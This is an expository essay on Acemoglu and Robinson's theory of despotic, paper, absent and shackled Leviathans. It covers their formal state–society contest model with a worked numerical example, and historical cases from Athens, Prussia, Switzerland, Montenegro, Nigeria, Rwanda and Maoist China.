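# Despotic, paper and absent Leviathans: three ways the balance between state and society fails

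## State power, the power of society, and the corridor between them

The Despotic, Paper and Absent Leviathans are three kinds of political failure in a theory of liberty by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. "Leviathan" is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Under a Despotic Leviathan, rulers command a capable state and the public cannot restrain them. A Paper Leviathan has the ministries and titles of a state but can do little, and its people cannot hold it to account either. Under an Absent Leviathan, no central authority has effective power, and whatever order exists rests on custom. The theory's success case is the Shackled Leviathan, a capable state that an organised society keeps in check. *The Narrow Corridor* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) explains the theory at length for general readers and presents it as a reply to Hobbes.

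### Hobbes's claim and the reply to it

Hobbes, writing during the English Civil War of the 1640s, began with two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it. With no power above them they become enemies, and even a strong man has reason to be afraid, because others can combine against him. Hobbes called this condition "Warre". Even without constant fighting, a standing readiness to fight was enough to stop people from planting, building and trading. The way out was "a common Power to keep them all in awe", which he called Leviathan, after the sea monster in the Book of Job. People could create it by covenant, each agreeing with every other to submit, or a conqueror could impose it. Hobbes thought the consequences would be the same either way, and he treated the choice between monarchy, aristocracy and democracy as a matter of convenience.

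Acemoglu and Robinson accept much of Hobbes's argument. They cite estimates by the psychologist Steven Pinker for 27 stateless societies, in which violence killed more than 500 people per 100,000 a year, against a murder rate of 1 or less in western and northern Europe today. At the higher rate, they estimate, a person has about a one in four chance of dying violently within fifty years. They disagree with Hobbes on two points. Some stateless societies do keep the peace, through tightly restrictive customs that Acemoglu and Robinson call a cage of norms. And a Leviathan that ends Warre may then turn on its own subjects.

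Their starkest case for the second point is administrative. In 1938 the Nazi government wanted to expel the Jews of newly annexed Austria, but the paperwork was slow. Adolf Eichmann brought the finance ministry, the tax office, the police and the Jewish community's leaders into a single assembly line. A person went in with property and came out with a passport and an order to leave. In eight months 45,000 people had gone. The state's administrative capacity was part of what made it so dangerous. In their account, the state is "Janus-faced" because the same officials and police who settle disputes and protect the weak can also imprison and kill. On this view, how officials treat people depends on whether anyone outside the elite has a say in how they use their power.

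One remedy would be to divide power within the state. The authors test this idea on the Sumerian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which the gods answer complaints about a tyrannical king by creating his equal, Enkidu, to contain him. The two fight, become friends and join forces. The authors conclude that one part of an elite can check another only while people outside the elite are ready to defend those checks. Their historical example is the United States Bill of Rights. The constitution that James Madison and his allies drafted in 1787 had no bill of rights, and Madison conceded one because state conventions would not otherwise ratify. The example also shows a formal check at work, since a ratifying convention is itself one. The authors accept this and say that formal powers and popular pressure strengthen each other.

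### Liberty as freedom from domination

*The Narrow Corridor* uses "liberty" to mean more than being left alone by the government. It starts from John Locke's view that people are free when they can act and use their possessions without depending on another person's will. It then adopts the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of "dominance", which means living at the mercy of someone who could harm you arbitrarily, whether or not he ever does. Pettit's examples are a wife whose husband can beat her without redress, an employee who dares not complain, and a debtor who needs the moneylender's good grace. People who know they could be harmed watch the other person's moods and adjust what they do.

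Domination makes people unfree whether it comes from a secret policeman, a warlord, an employer, or a council of elders applying custom. A state may be the only thing strong enough to end the private kinds. This standard is demanding, and even the countries Acemoglu and Robinson treat as successes have often missed it. They note that in 1930, 44 of the 89 counties along Route 66 had "sundown towns", which barred Black people after dark. Black travellers there were not free by this standard, even though the United States already had elections and a Bill of Rights.

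### The two axes

The theory places every society on two scales, one of which is the power of the state. This power includes state capacity, the state's ability to achieve objectives such as enforcing laws, taxing, building roads or waging war. Capacity depends above all on having officials across the territory with the means and motive to carry out instructions. Tax revenue as a share of national income is a rough measure of capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, put this share at close to 50 per cent in western and northern Europe and below 10 per cent in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

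The scale also holds something quite different. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a set of slides for a World Bank lecture, define the power of the state as the capability of state institutions together with the ability of elites to dominate everyone else. These often go together, but they need not. A junta may be able to jail any critic in the capital and still fail to run a clinic two hundred miles away, and it is hard to say how high on the scale such a government belongs. (The sociologist Michael Mann, whose definition of capacity the authors borrow in the 2022 article, treats the two as separate kinds of power.)

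The other scale is the power of society, meaning the ability of everyone outside the elite to act together and resist those above them. Acting together is hard because of what economists call the collective action problem. Everyone in a group may gain from a protest, but each member is tempted to stay at home and let the others take the risk. Revolts and petitions sometimes overcome this problem, but elections and assemblies do so more reliably because they give people a regular occasion to act.

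Norms against hierarchy also count towards the power of society. The Tiv of Nigeria, who had no state before British rule, used accusations of witchcraft to bring down anyone who grew too powerful. This gives the Tiv a high score, but an accusation that can stop a chief from rising is of little use for supervising a tax office. Each axis therefore combines strengths that don't always occur together. The framework also leaves out conflicts within society and within the elite, which its authors concede is "a huge simplification".

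### The corridor

The book's central diagram plots the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. Most premodern societies start near the bottom left, with little of either. Where the state starts out stronger than society, the path climbs steeply as rulers use their growing advantage to weaken anyone who might check them. Where society starts out stronger, people strip would-be rulers of power and the state weakens. The corridor is the band between these two paths, where neither side can overpower the other and both gain strength over time.

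The corridor does not reach the bottom left corner, where state and society are both very weak. In this account, the only possible outcomes there are a despot or no state at all. A balance becomes possible only once each side has built some basic capability.

China is the book's example of the Despotic Leviathan, high on the axis for the state's power and low on the axis for society's. The book treats labour camps as a symptom of despotism, which it defines by ordinary people's lack of any means to influence how officials use the state's power. The Tiv are its example of the Absent Leviathan, with a strong society and hardly any state. The United States and Britain are in the corridor as Shackled Leviathans. Colombia is the book's usual example of a Paper Leviathan, whose rulers may behave like despots without a despot's capacity. The printed diagram has no label for this type, and where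 it belongs is open to dispute.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a state that develops inside the corridor ends up with more capacity than a despotic one. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued that a country should build strong institutions first and admit wide participation later. Acemoglu and Robinson reply, based on a formal model, that rulers who already dominate society have less reason to keep building capacity. In their book they also argue that officials cannot tax accurately or root out corruption unless people tell them the truth, and people who fear the state keep quiet.

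### The Red Queen effect in Athens

A continuing race between state and society, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the Red Queen effect, keeps a society in the corridor. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's story in which Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can and remain under the same tree. Unlike Carroll's runners, who gain nothing, both sides in the corridor become more capable. When officials take on new tasks, people organise to watch them, and a better organised public makes new demands that officials need more capacity to meet. The two sides cooperate as well as compete, since people who believe they can control the state are more willing to let it grow. But if each side sets out to destroy the other, one of them may win, and the society then leaves the corridor.

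Ancient Athens is the main early example. By the start of the sixth century BC a few rich families were competing for the office of Archon, or chief magistrate. Many poorer citizens had pledged their bodies as security for loans and had lost their freedom and their rights as citizens. In 594 BC Solon, a trader and military commander whom both rich and poor found acceptable, became Archon for a year. He cancelled the contracts that held debtors in bondage, banned loans secured on a person's body and made it illegal to enserf an Athenian. More men could now take part in the popular assembly. Solon reserved the highest offices for the wealthy, which kept the elite on his side, but he also set up a council of 400 and let anyone bring a lawsuit. His Hubris Law made it a crime to humiliate or intimidate anyone, including slaves.

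Solon strengthened the state in the same year. He abolished all of his predecessor Draco's laws except the one on homicide, in which he gave state magistrates a role that had belonged to a traditional chief. According to the book, his land reform freed tenants from paying a sixth of their produce and gave them their fields. Acemoglu and Robinson (2016) had been more careful in *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions*, where they admitted that nobody fully understands what the reform involved.

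In this framework, the balance soon shifted toward the state. Solon went into exile for ten years so that he would not be tempted to alter his laws, and conflict between the elite and the citizens returned. Peisistratos wounded himself, persuaded the citizens to grant him a bodyguard, and used it to seize the city. As tyrant, he sent circuit judges into the countryside, built roads and issued the first Athenian coins.

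Society's power caught up with the state's in 508 BC, when a popular uprising put Cleisthenes in charge. He abolished the four old tribes, which were based on kinship, and created ten new ones out of local districts. A new council of 500 drew its members by lot. Each man could serve for one year at a time and at most twice in his life, so most Athenian men sat on it at some point. Cleisthenes also extended taxation, and within a few decades the state employed about 700 men in the region around Athens and another 700 abroad, according to Aristotle.

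He also turned the old custom of shunning into a law against politicians who became too powerful. Once a year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If at least 6,000 people voted and at least half of them were in favour, every citizen wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*. The man named most often had to leave Athens for ten years. Themistocles, who had planned the naval victory over Persia at Salamis, was ostracised around 476 BC. The Athenians ostracised only fifteen people in 180 years. Acemoglu (2015), in *Political Economy of State Building*, describes the law as a threat "off the equilibrium path", meaning that it restrained politicians mostly without being used.

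Athens illustrates the theory persuasively but is weaker as proof. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote, and slaves staffed part of the administration, so by Acemoglu and Robinson's own definition of liberty most of the people living there were not free. If Peisistratos's state-building as a tyrant and the uprising that followed the tyranny are both the Red Queen at work, it also isn't obvious what event in Athens would have counted against the theory. Their best answer is that even the tyrants needed popular support and had to respect Solon's reforms, which historians can at least check.

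### How the names changed

The terms took several years to settle. In a lecture in Munich in November 2015, Acemoglu sorted weak states by the cause of their weakness. Some were "stunted from the bottom" because a well-organised society would not let a state develop. Others, which he called Paper Leviathans, were "stunted from the top" because those in power had reasons not to build one. In the 2016 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that Colombia's state was weak for both reasons. They also introduced the "Real Leviathan", a capable state ruling over a powerless society. Their leading example was Rwanda, which Acemoglu had listed as a Paper Leviathan in the lecture.

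The 2019 book used "Despotic" in place of "Real". In a parallel, more technical line of work, the 2017 working paper *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* already had the plainer terms in its title. The resulting article, which went online in August 2022 and appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2023, used the same terms.

| Situation | 2015 lecture | 2016 paper | 2019 book | 2022–23 article |
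|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society blocks the state | Stunted from the bottom (Tiv, Lebanon) | No state forms (Tiv) | Absent Leviathan (Tiv, Lebanon) | Weak state (Montenegro) |
| Capable state dominates society | No separate name | Real Leviathan (Rwanda, China) | Despotic Leviathan (China) | Despotic state (Prussia) |
| Formal authority, little capacity, little control by society | Paper Leviathan, stunted from the top (Colombia) | Paper Leviathan (Colombia) | Paper Leviathan | No separate name |
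| State and society in balance | Region II (Athens, England) | Inclusive political institutions (Athens, England) | Shackled Leviathan (United States, Britain) | Inclusive state (Switzerland) |

The numbering of the regions also changed. Region I contains the Tiv in the lecture and the despotic state in the article. More importantly, the article's column has a gap because the Paper Leviathan is not one of the three long-run outcomes in its model.

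## A model of why the failures persist

Many despotic and stateless societies stay as they are for centuries, even though dominant rulers could go on building the state and people who have kept rulers down could let a modest state grow. Acemoglu and Robinson explain this in their 2023 article with a model in which a lopsided contest between state and society discourages both from investing. The model's three lasting outcomes are the weak state (the Absent Leviathan), the despotic state (the Despotic Leviathan) and the inclusive state (the Shackled Leviathan).

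### The contest

The model has two players, society and the elite that controls the state. Society has a stock of power, x, and the elite has a stock of state capacity, s, both between 0 and 1. Both stocks depreciate at a constant rate, δ, as tax registers go out of date and associations lose members, so each player has to invest δ to keep its stock from falling.

Investment costs more for a player who starts below a low threshold, γ, and the extra cost per unit equals the player's distance from that threshold. In support, Acemoglu and Robinson cite the historian John Brewer's work on the British excise. The government needed trained, paid and supervised officers all over the country before it could collect that tax effectively, and once it had them, expanding the system was cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson argue the same about society, using Charles Tilly's study of British protest between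 1758 and 1833. People first had to create national associations, which later campaigns could use.

The two sides compete for the economy's whole output, which the basic version fixes at 1. The elite wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ is a random shock that may favour either side. The elite's chance of winning is H(s − x), the probability that the shock is no larger than the gap between the two capacities. Society's chance is H(x − s). The slope of H, written h, measures how much a little more capacity would improve a player's chances.

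The authors assume that h peaks when x and s are equal and falls off in the same way whichever side is ahead. When the two sides are evenly matched, a little extra strength may well decide the contest. When one side is far ahead, it would probably win anyway, so neither has much reason to invest. Economists call this the discouragement effect. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* describes it as a sequence in which the weaker player gives up and the stronger, who was investing partly to stay ahead, then eases off. The working paper also cites laboratory experiments and research on business innovation as evidence of the effect.

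Each player invests until the marginal benefit, h, equals the marginal cost. If c′ is the marginal cost of investment, its inverse, (c′)⁻¹, converts a given benefit into the amount worth investing. The article's equation 7 gives the resulting rates of change, with a dot over a letter for change over time:

ẋ = max{(c′ₓ)⁻¹[h(x − s) − max(γₓ − x, 0)], 0} − δ

ṡ = max{(c′ₛ)⁻¹[h(s − x) − max(γₛ − s, 0)], 0} − δ

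Each line starts with the benefit of extra capacity and subtracts the surcharge if the player is below the threshold. It then converts the result into investment, which cannot be negative, and subtracts wear.

Proposition 1 of the article states that, under its assumptions about costs and shocks, this system has exactly three stable outcomes:

- **Inclusive state:** x = 1 and s = 1.
- **Despotic state:** x = 0, with s somewhere between γₛ and 1.
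- **Weak state:** s = 0, with x somewhere between γₓ and 1.

An outcome is stable if a polity returns to it after a small disturbance. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

### A worked example

Let h(z) = 0.75(1 − z²) for gaps z between −1 and 1. Let the marginal cost of investing an amount i be 0.2 + i for both sides, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3. Above the threshold, the marginal cost of investing just enough to stand still is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

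A polity that starts at s = 0.6 and x = 0.2 has a gap of 0.4, so the benefit of extra capacity is 0.75 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.63. The elite is above its threshold and grows at a rate of 0.63 − 0.3 = 0.33. A surcharge of 0.1 slows society's growth to 0.23. The gap widens slightly until society passes 0.3, after which both grow at the same rate. The state reaches its ceiling first, society catches up, and the polity ends at (1, 1).

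If x starts lower, at 0.1, and everything else stays the same, the benefit drops to about 0.56 and society's surcharge doubles to 0.2. Society still grows at first, but at a rate of only 0.06, compared with the elite's 0.26. The widening gap reduces the benefit of investing, which slows society further. Its capacity rises to about 0.12, then falls to zero. The state peaks at about 0.81 and then settles at 0.77, where h(s) equals the marginal cost of upkeep, 0.3.

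At that point the elite wins about 96 per cent of contests and would gain too little from building further. Society can't start investing again, because the first unit would cost 0.5 and bring a benefit of 0.3. For a state that begins at 0.6, the boundary between the two outcomes lies between x = 0.11 and x = 0.12. A polity just on the wrong side might for a while seem to be catching up.

The example gives both sides the same marginal cost of upkeep, although the article requires these costs to differ. That requirement rules out another resting point, where both players are above their thresholds but below 1. With equal costs, such a point would require a gap of 0.77 between the two players, which is impossible here because both values would lie between 0.3 and 1. Acemoglu and Robinson also use identical costs in their own simulation.

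### Capacity and shocks

In the example, the despotic state's capacity ends at 0.77 and the inclusive state's at 1. This result is the formal basis for the claim that a state grows most capable when society can stand up to it. The size of the gap means little because the maximum of 1 is a convention. The ranking also depends on what elites want. In the basic version, they build capacity only to win a contest at home, and an extension adds the motive of raising output. If a king builds an army because his neighbour has one, the equations can represent this only as a one-off increase in s.

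Such a push can have very different effects. Suppose that a war adds 0.2 to state capacity in three polities with the costs and shocks of the worked example:

| Start (x, s) | Outcome without the war | Outcome with the war |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | Weak state | Weak state |
| (0.6, 0.1) | Weak state | Inclusive state |
| (0.15, 0.6) | Inclusive state | Despotic state |

Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war", but in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the effect of war depends on whether the state or society was stronger beforehand. The same is true of new technology or a change in trade. They suggest that this is why scholars keep finding counter-examples to every theory that explains state capacity by a single structural cause.

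It also makes the model hard to refute, because a historian who cannot measure x and s before a war can fit the model to almost any result afterwards. The model does make some predictions that could fail. If society's starting capacity is held constant, a state that starts with middling capacity should end up more capable than one that starts very weak or very strong. Despotism should get harder to escape the longer it lasts. And if the same pro-state shock hits two polities with equally strong societies, the one with the stronger state should be more likely to turn despotic.

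Testing these claims requires a source for countries' positions on the two axes that is independent of the theory. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to supply one by having language models score countries over time. It puts Lebanon at about 4.8 for society and 1.9 for the state, and Somalia at 4.6 and 2.6, both deep in the weak-state region. The scores are a useful start, but the models were probably trained on discussions of *The Narrow Corridor* and may partly be repeating the book's judgements.

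The fact that the equations produce a corridor is not strong evidence either, because quite different equations can produce one too. *The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model* (2025) adapts mathematics first developed for battles between armies. Its stable, democratic regime depends on an "inclusive" state and a "patriotic" society, and the paper explicitly makes no empirical claim. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) proposes simple competitive systems, of the kind biologists use for rival species, as another way to quantify the idea.

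### How short-sighted the players have to be

Players in the main version consider only the current contest. The article's Proposition 3 covers players who also care about the future, and its result is less gloomy. The same three outcomes survive if the players are impatient enough, but only the inclusive state survives if they are patient enough. A patient society at zero would accept heavy sacrifices for a while to cross the threshold and then enjoy an even contest. A patient elite with no state would do the same.

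Acemoglu and Robinson defend impatience as realistic, since ruling families die out, kings fall in battle and rivals conquer whole states. But their numerical example reproduces the short-sighted results only when the discount rate is at least 100, which means that a generation of players lasts, on average, a hundredth of a unit of time. Neglect removes 0.1 of capacity per unit, so an abandoned state takes ten units to decay from full capacity to nothing. Even if those ten units lasted a hundred years, a new generation would have to take over about every five weeks.

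These numbers are illustrative, and other values might require less impatience. Still, dynastic accidents seem a poor explanation for impatience on that scale. The collective action problem may explain it better. The model treats society as one person, but when everyone is tempted to leave the organising to others, a society of patient people can behave like a single, very impatient player.

The economist Avinash Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of *The Narrow Corridor*, makes a related complaint, that "state" and "society" need unpacking. (An international organisation, whose members are themselves states, would fit the two-player scheme even less easily.)

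### Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro

The article illustrates the three outcomes with European polities that were alike in many ways. Switzerland and Brandenburg-Prussia shared an inheritance from the Holy Roman Empire, although Prussia proper lay outside it. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous, with herding economies and clans. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the different outcomes to the initial strength of the state, which was nonexistent in Montenegro, slight in the Swiss cantons, and greater in Brandenburg.

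In 1291 men from Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore to defend one another and agreed on a way to settle disputes. They refused any judge who had bought his office or came from outside their valleys, which undercut the Habsburg dukes, their formal overlords. When the Habsburgs used force to help the local elites, the three cantons defeated them at Morgarten in 1315. A larger confederacy won again at Sempach in 1386. The threat of war led self-governing communities to accept more central authority, and from 1415 delegates from all the cantons met regularly.

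In Brandenburg-Prussia, war tipped the balance toward the ruler. Brandenburg may have lost half its population in the Thirty Years War. Frederick William, who became Elector in 1640, wanted a better army and had to negotiate for the money with the Estates, the assemblies representing the nobility and other privileged groups. In 1653 he obtained 530,000 thalers over six years. He exempted the nobles from tax in return, but he won the right to collect the money himself, and so began to build a bureaucracy. He then taxed without consent, stripped the Estates of their militias and had leading opponents arrested or intimidated. By 1659 the Estates had retreated to local business.

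Montenegro fought the Ottomans continually and still did not acquire a state. Until the early 1850s its ruler was a bishop, the Vladika, who could not coerce the clans. He had to accommodate the feud so far that a law code of 1796 left unpunished a man who killed his attacker on the spot after being struck. When Vladika Njegoš tried to create a senate and a guard in the 1840s, two clans revolted. His nephew Danilo made himself a secular prince and tried to raise taxes in 1853. Three clans responded by declaring themselves an independent state, and a member of one of them killed Danilo in 1860.

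These histories are better evidence that the mechanism operates than that small differences caused the outcomes. The article dates those differences to "around 1600". By then the Swiss had been taking oaths, holding assemblies and winning wars for three centuries, and the Confederacy had been effectively independent since 1499. Much of what the article treats as a starting condition therefore looks like the outcome it is meant to explain. Three chosen cases also cannot separate the effect of the state's initial strength from the effects of other differences, such as Prussia's landed nobility or the Swiss cities.

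The comparison of state capacity also relies on a weak estimate of Swiss tax revenue. Prussia's tax revenue was about 5 per cent of national income in 1860. The Swiss central government took only about 1.8 per cent between 1860 and 1880, but the cantons collected much more, and the authors found no estimates of how much. They used figures from 1965 instead, when local income taxes raised over 11 times as much as federal ones and local corporate taxes over 4 times as much. From these they estimate the Swiss total for 1860 at about 10 per cent, twice the Prussian figure, and call this conservative. But the federal government levied no income tax before the 1930s, so its 1.8 per cent came from other sources, and the 1965 income tax ratios are a poor guide to how much more the cantons collected in 1860.

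Switzerland may well have taxed more heavily than Prussia. A comparison of their courts, which the article makes only in a footnote, supports the same ranking and requires no extrapolation. Swiss communes elected their magistrates, while feudal lords controlled Prussia's local courts and the Prussian central government struggled to carry out many of its policies.

### States strong by consent

Acemoglu's 2005 paper *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* proposed a different route to a capable and accountable state. His 2026 lecture slides, *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, work through that argument before turning to the contest.

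A ruler taxes citizens and can spend some of the money on public goods, such as roads and courts, that raise output in the next period. Citizens can hide what they produce, but they lose a share of it in doing so. The ruler sets the tax rate equal to that share, because at any higher rate everyone would hide everything. If the share is small, the ruler will collect little from a richer economy and has no reason to build roads. If it is very large, taxes are so high that citizens stop making an effort. Output is highest between these extremes. For instance, if public goods and private effort count equally in production, and the cost of public goods rises with the square of the amount, output peaks at a tax rate of one third.

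Acemoglu then lets citizens replace the ruler, at a cost that varies unpredictably. The pattern is much the same. A ruler taxes too much if he is nearly impossible to remove, and doesn't invest if he could lose office at any moment, because someone else would enjoy the benefits. The model so far doesn't explain why governments in rich democracies spend more on public goods than most governments in Africa, even though they face tighter control.

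He answers by supposing that rulers and citizens deal with each other repeatedly and remember what happened. Citizens who can easily dismiss a ruler will tolerate high taxes as long as the money is spent on public goods, and they dismiss any ruler who breaks this bargain. He calls such states "consensually strong". The bargain requires that citizens can easily remove rulers and that rulers value office enough to keep their side of it, but citizens don't have to match the state's capacity.

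Acemoglu's argument is a reply to the economist Mancur Olson, who compared early rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, but one who settles down taxes moderately because he expects to collect again. On that view, a secure ruler should govern better. Acemoglu points to Mobutu in Zaire, Mugabe in Zimbabwe and the Duvaliers in Haiti, who held power for decades and were among the most kleptocratic rulers of their time. A few dictators cannot settle the matter, but they show that long tenure is not enough to make a ruler govern well.

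The two models complement each other. The 2005 model takes the difficulty of removing a ruler as given. But a ruler who has a capable police force and faces a disorganised public can make removal harder, and the contest model describes how such an imbalance arises and lasts. The contest model lacks the bargain, because its elite and society fight over a prize and neither can promise the other anything.

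### The missing Paper Leviathan

A Paper Leviathan, where state and society are both weak, doesn't look much like either the despotic or the weak outcome of the contest. In the 2026 slides, Acemoglu uses an extended version of the model in which φₛ measures how much state capacity adds to output. He suggests treating the Paper Leviathan as the despotic outcome when φₛ is very low, so that rulers face no opposition but also have little to gain from building state capacity.

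The worked example shows that this achieves little. Capacity adds nothing to output there, so φₛ is already zero, and the state still settles at 0.77. Higher building costs would lower that only modestly, because the article's assumptions require the marginal cost of upkeep to stay below h(0) − γ, which is 0.45 here, and that keeps the state above 0.63. The result is a somewhat less capable despotic state, but one still far more capable than a government that cannot run a clinic.

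An extension in the article's appendix looks more promising because it deals with polities where both sides are weak. In the main version, a polity that starts with nothing on either side grows into an inclusive state, which is hard to reconcile with the many early societies that were despotic or stateless. In the extension, the surcharge depends on relative strength. When both sides are below the threshold, the weaker one faces a surcharge and the stronger one gets a discount, so any gap between them widens. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that no balance can start near zero, as in the book's diagram, where the corridor stops short of the bottom left corner.

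That conclusion seems too strong for the equations. If x and s are equal, the surcharge vanishes and both grow, because evenly matched players gain from investing under the article's assumptions. With the worked example's numbers, even a start at x = 0.01 and s = 0.02 leads to (1, 1), since both sides leave the corner before the gap has widened much.

Even if the conclusion held, a Paper Leviathan would not last in the extension. Polities pass through the region where state and society are both weak, but none settles there. An elite with almost no state and no organised opposition still gains by building a state. More capacity never harms the elite in any version of the model, so its only reason to stop building is the cost. To last, a Paper Leviathan would need rulers who lose something when the state becomes more capable, as Acemoglu and Robinson believe Colombia's politicians did.

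## The Despotic Leviathan

For Acemoglu and Robinson, a capable state is despotic when people outside the elite have no say in how it is run. These people cannot refuse an order, get a bad policy corrected or replace whoever is in charge.

A reviewer of *The Narrow Corridor* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that this definition is too collective. The reviewer points out that elected assemblies can also be despotic, and would define despotism as the absence of individual liberty. An organised majority can dominate a minority, as white residents did in the sundown towns, but Acemoglu and Robinson would call that a failure of liberty in a country whose state is not despotic, because many people outside the elite could still influence it.

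### A dictator without much of a state

Many dictators lack the capacity that a Despotic Leviathan requires. In 1993 the writer Wole Soyinka crossed from Benin into Nigeria, then under military rule, and set out for Lagos, normally a two-hour drive. He covered only about 50 kilometres in five hours because gangs had set up roadblocks and were charging tolls in cash or petrol. By 1994 General Sani Abacha was president. He killed opponents and stole at least $3.5 billion, but Lagos had no public electricity or running water. When a senior policeman went missing, his colleagues searched the water under a bridge for six hours and found 23 bodies, but not his, before giving up.

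Acemoglu and Robinson judge that Nigeria's government could not have imposed order even if it had wanted to. Michael Mann distinguishes "despotic" power, the ability to make policy without consulting society, from "infrastructural" power, the ability to reach into society and carry policy out. A Despotic Leviathan has both. Abacha had plenty of despotic power but very little infrastructural power, while the early modern British state was the other way round.

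### Rwanda's army, cattle and forced labour

In their 2016 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson trace Rwanda's state to the Nyiginya kingdom, which a cattle owner named Ndori founded in the seventeenth century. Ndori lent cows to people in return for their political support, a system called *ubuhake*. Chiefs had called up relatives for each fight, but Ndori created a permanent army, organised in named companies under generals. One of his successors, Gisanura, claimed all the land and cows in the kingdom. Under the next king, service in the army became hereditary. In Prussia, the ruler's army led to a tax administration, but the Nyiginya kingdom had no bureaucracy. The king and his soldiers collected food and livestock as they moved around the country.

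Land was scarce by the 1840s, and around 1870 local chiefs imposed a much harsher system called *uburetwa*. Families had to hand over a large part of their crops and spend half their time on unpaid labour. Only Hutu were subject to it, so chiefs had to decide who was Hutu. The word "Hutu" previously had several meanings, including any foreigner and, perhaps originally, the menials who supplied the army. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the chiefs turned the difference between Hutu and Tutsi into a fixed status before any colonial power arrived, although the Belgians almost certainly made the division worse.

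The Tutsi monarchy fell in the years before independence. Hutu-led governments took over and kept the state's power to compel the population. Juvénal Habyarimana eventually set up a one-party dictatorship that forced farmers to grow coffee and other export crops. In 1994, after Habyarimana's death, officials at every level of the state organised the genocide of the Tutsi. They mobilised hundreds of thousands of ordinary people, who killed at least half a million others in about three months.

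The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), an army made up mostly of Tutsi refugees, defeated that government in July 1994 and has ruled ever since. When it took power, about 40 per cent of the population had died or left the country, and 40 per cent of civil servants were dead or gone, according to the International Growth Centre (2018). The records no longer existed, and the fleeing government had taken the central bank's reserves. Yet two years later, wrote the Rwanda scholar Filip Reyntjens, "Rwanda was again administered from top to bottom." Foreign aid helped, but many countries have received aid after a war without regaining nearly as much administrative control.

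### Obedience as a form of capacity

Acemoglu and Robinson relay a possible explanation that people with a long history of central rule learn to obey whoever holds power. Heldring (2019) tested this idea in *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* by reconstructing when each part of the country came under the Nyiginya kingdom. He reasoned that if people had learned obedience, places with a longer history of central rule should have been more violent when the government ordered killing and calmer when it wanted peace.

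He found both patterns. An extra century under the kingdom was associated with roughly twice as much violence during the genocide, and with 37 per cent fewer violent events in the years just before and after, when governments were fighting rebels and wanted order. Both effects were stronger where more people owned radios and so could hear what the government wanted.

Places that the kingdom absorbed early might have differed from the rest in other ways, so Heldring used a village's distance from Nyanza, an early capital from which the kingdom had expanded. Nyanza matters little to the state today, and archaeological and soil data suggest that the area was not unusual before the kingdom arrived. Distance from it should therefore affect modern violence mainly through the date of conquest. The results held under this test. The reversal between war and genocide is probably better evidence, though,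 because it is hard to think of a fixed feature of a village that would make it less violent in 1992 and more violent in 1994.

Heldring also ran an experiment with 420 people who lived on either side of a border that the kingdom had abandoned long ago. Each participant had to follow, in private, a simple rule that cost them money. People on the side with the longer history of central rule followed it more faithfully, and where participants had grown up mattered more than where they now lived. National survey data showed a similar difference. In areas with longer state presence, people were just as likely to attend village meetings but less likely to speak, and government representatives more often did all the talking.

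The areas with longer state presence also saw more killing in 1994, which complicates these later findings. People there may keep quiet because of what they or their parents lived through, rather than because of a centuries-old norm. The calm before the genocide is harder to explain this way.

If Heldring is right, Rwanda also creates a difficulty for the theory's two axes, because a single trait moves the country on both. He found that people's readiness to comply had lasted, but he found no link between a longer history of central rule and better local services or higher local government spending today. That readiness increases the state's power, because orders get carried out, and reduces society's power, because nobody organises against them. It also makes tax revenue a poor guide to state capacity. By World Bank figures, Rwanda's tax revenue was only around 9 per cent of national income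 at the time of the genocide.

### Rwanda under the RPF

Paul Kagame, the RPF's leader, won the 2003 presidential election with 95 per cent of the vote, after every party in the legislature had endorsed him. In 2010 he won 93 per cent on a turnout of 98 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson describe bans on opposition parties, the murder of opponents, and the silencing of newspapers and associations. They cite a 2008 American embassy count in which Tutsi, a minority of the population, held two thirds of 118 senior posts. The researcher Marc Sommers found that local officials kept a file on what each person was supposed to be doing. After 2006 the government forced rural people to move, merged their plots and made them grow export crops.

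All this is coercive, but it can also raise output. *Developmental patrimonialism*, a working paper from a British-funded research programme, argues that in much of sub-Saharan Africa electoral competition feeds corruption and leaves governments with little interest in providing public goods. A ruling elite that is secure and wants development may do better, and Rwanda since 2000 fits that description in several respects, though not all.

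Robinson has moved some way towards this view. In 2016 he and Acemoglu described a state that governed without society's cooperation. Robinson (2024), in *Economic History in the era of Chinese Economic Growth*, writes that Rwanda's government draws on deep connections with society to mobilise people's energies, and that most of its public servants work unpaid. The two descriptions may refer to much the same behaviour. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a villager who attends every meeting, does the unpaid work and never objects is cooperating or afraid, and would learn more from what happens to a villager who refuses.

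### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn rural China into an industrial country, and taxed peasants heavily to pay for it. A famine followed, and estimates of its death toll vary widely. Acemoglu and Robinson give "possibly 45 million". Their account relies on *Tombstone*, a history by Yang Jisheng, whose father starved to death in 1959.

The commune of Huaidian shows how a famine could happen without a crop failure. Its autumn harvest in 1959 was 5.955 million kilos of grain, which was not unusually low, but the Communist Party had decided to take 6 million. Between September 1959 and the following June, 12,134 people died there, a third of the population. That implies a population of about 36,000 and a harvest of some 160 kilos per person, or a little under half a kilo a day for a year. Most of them could probably have lived on that, though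 it would have been a meagre diet.

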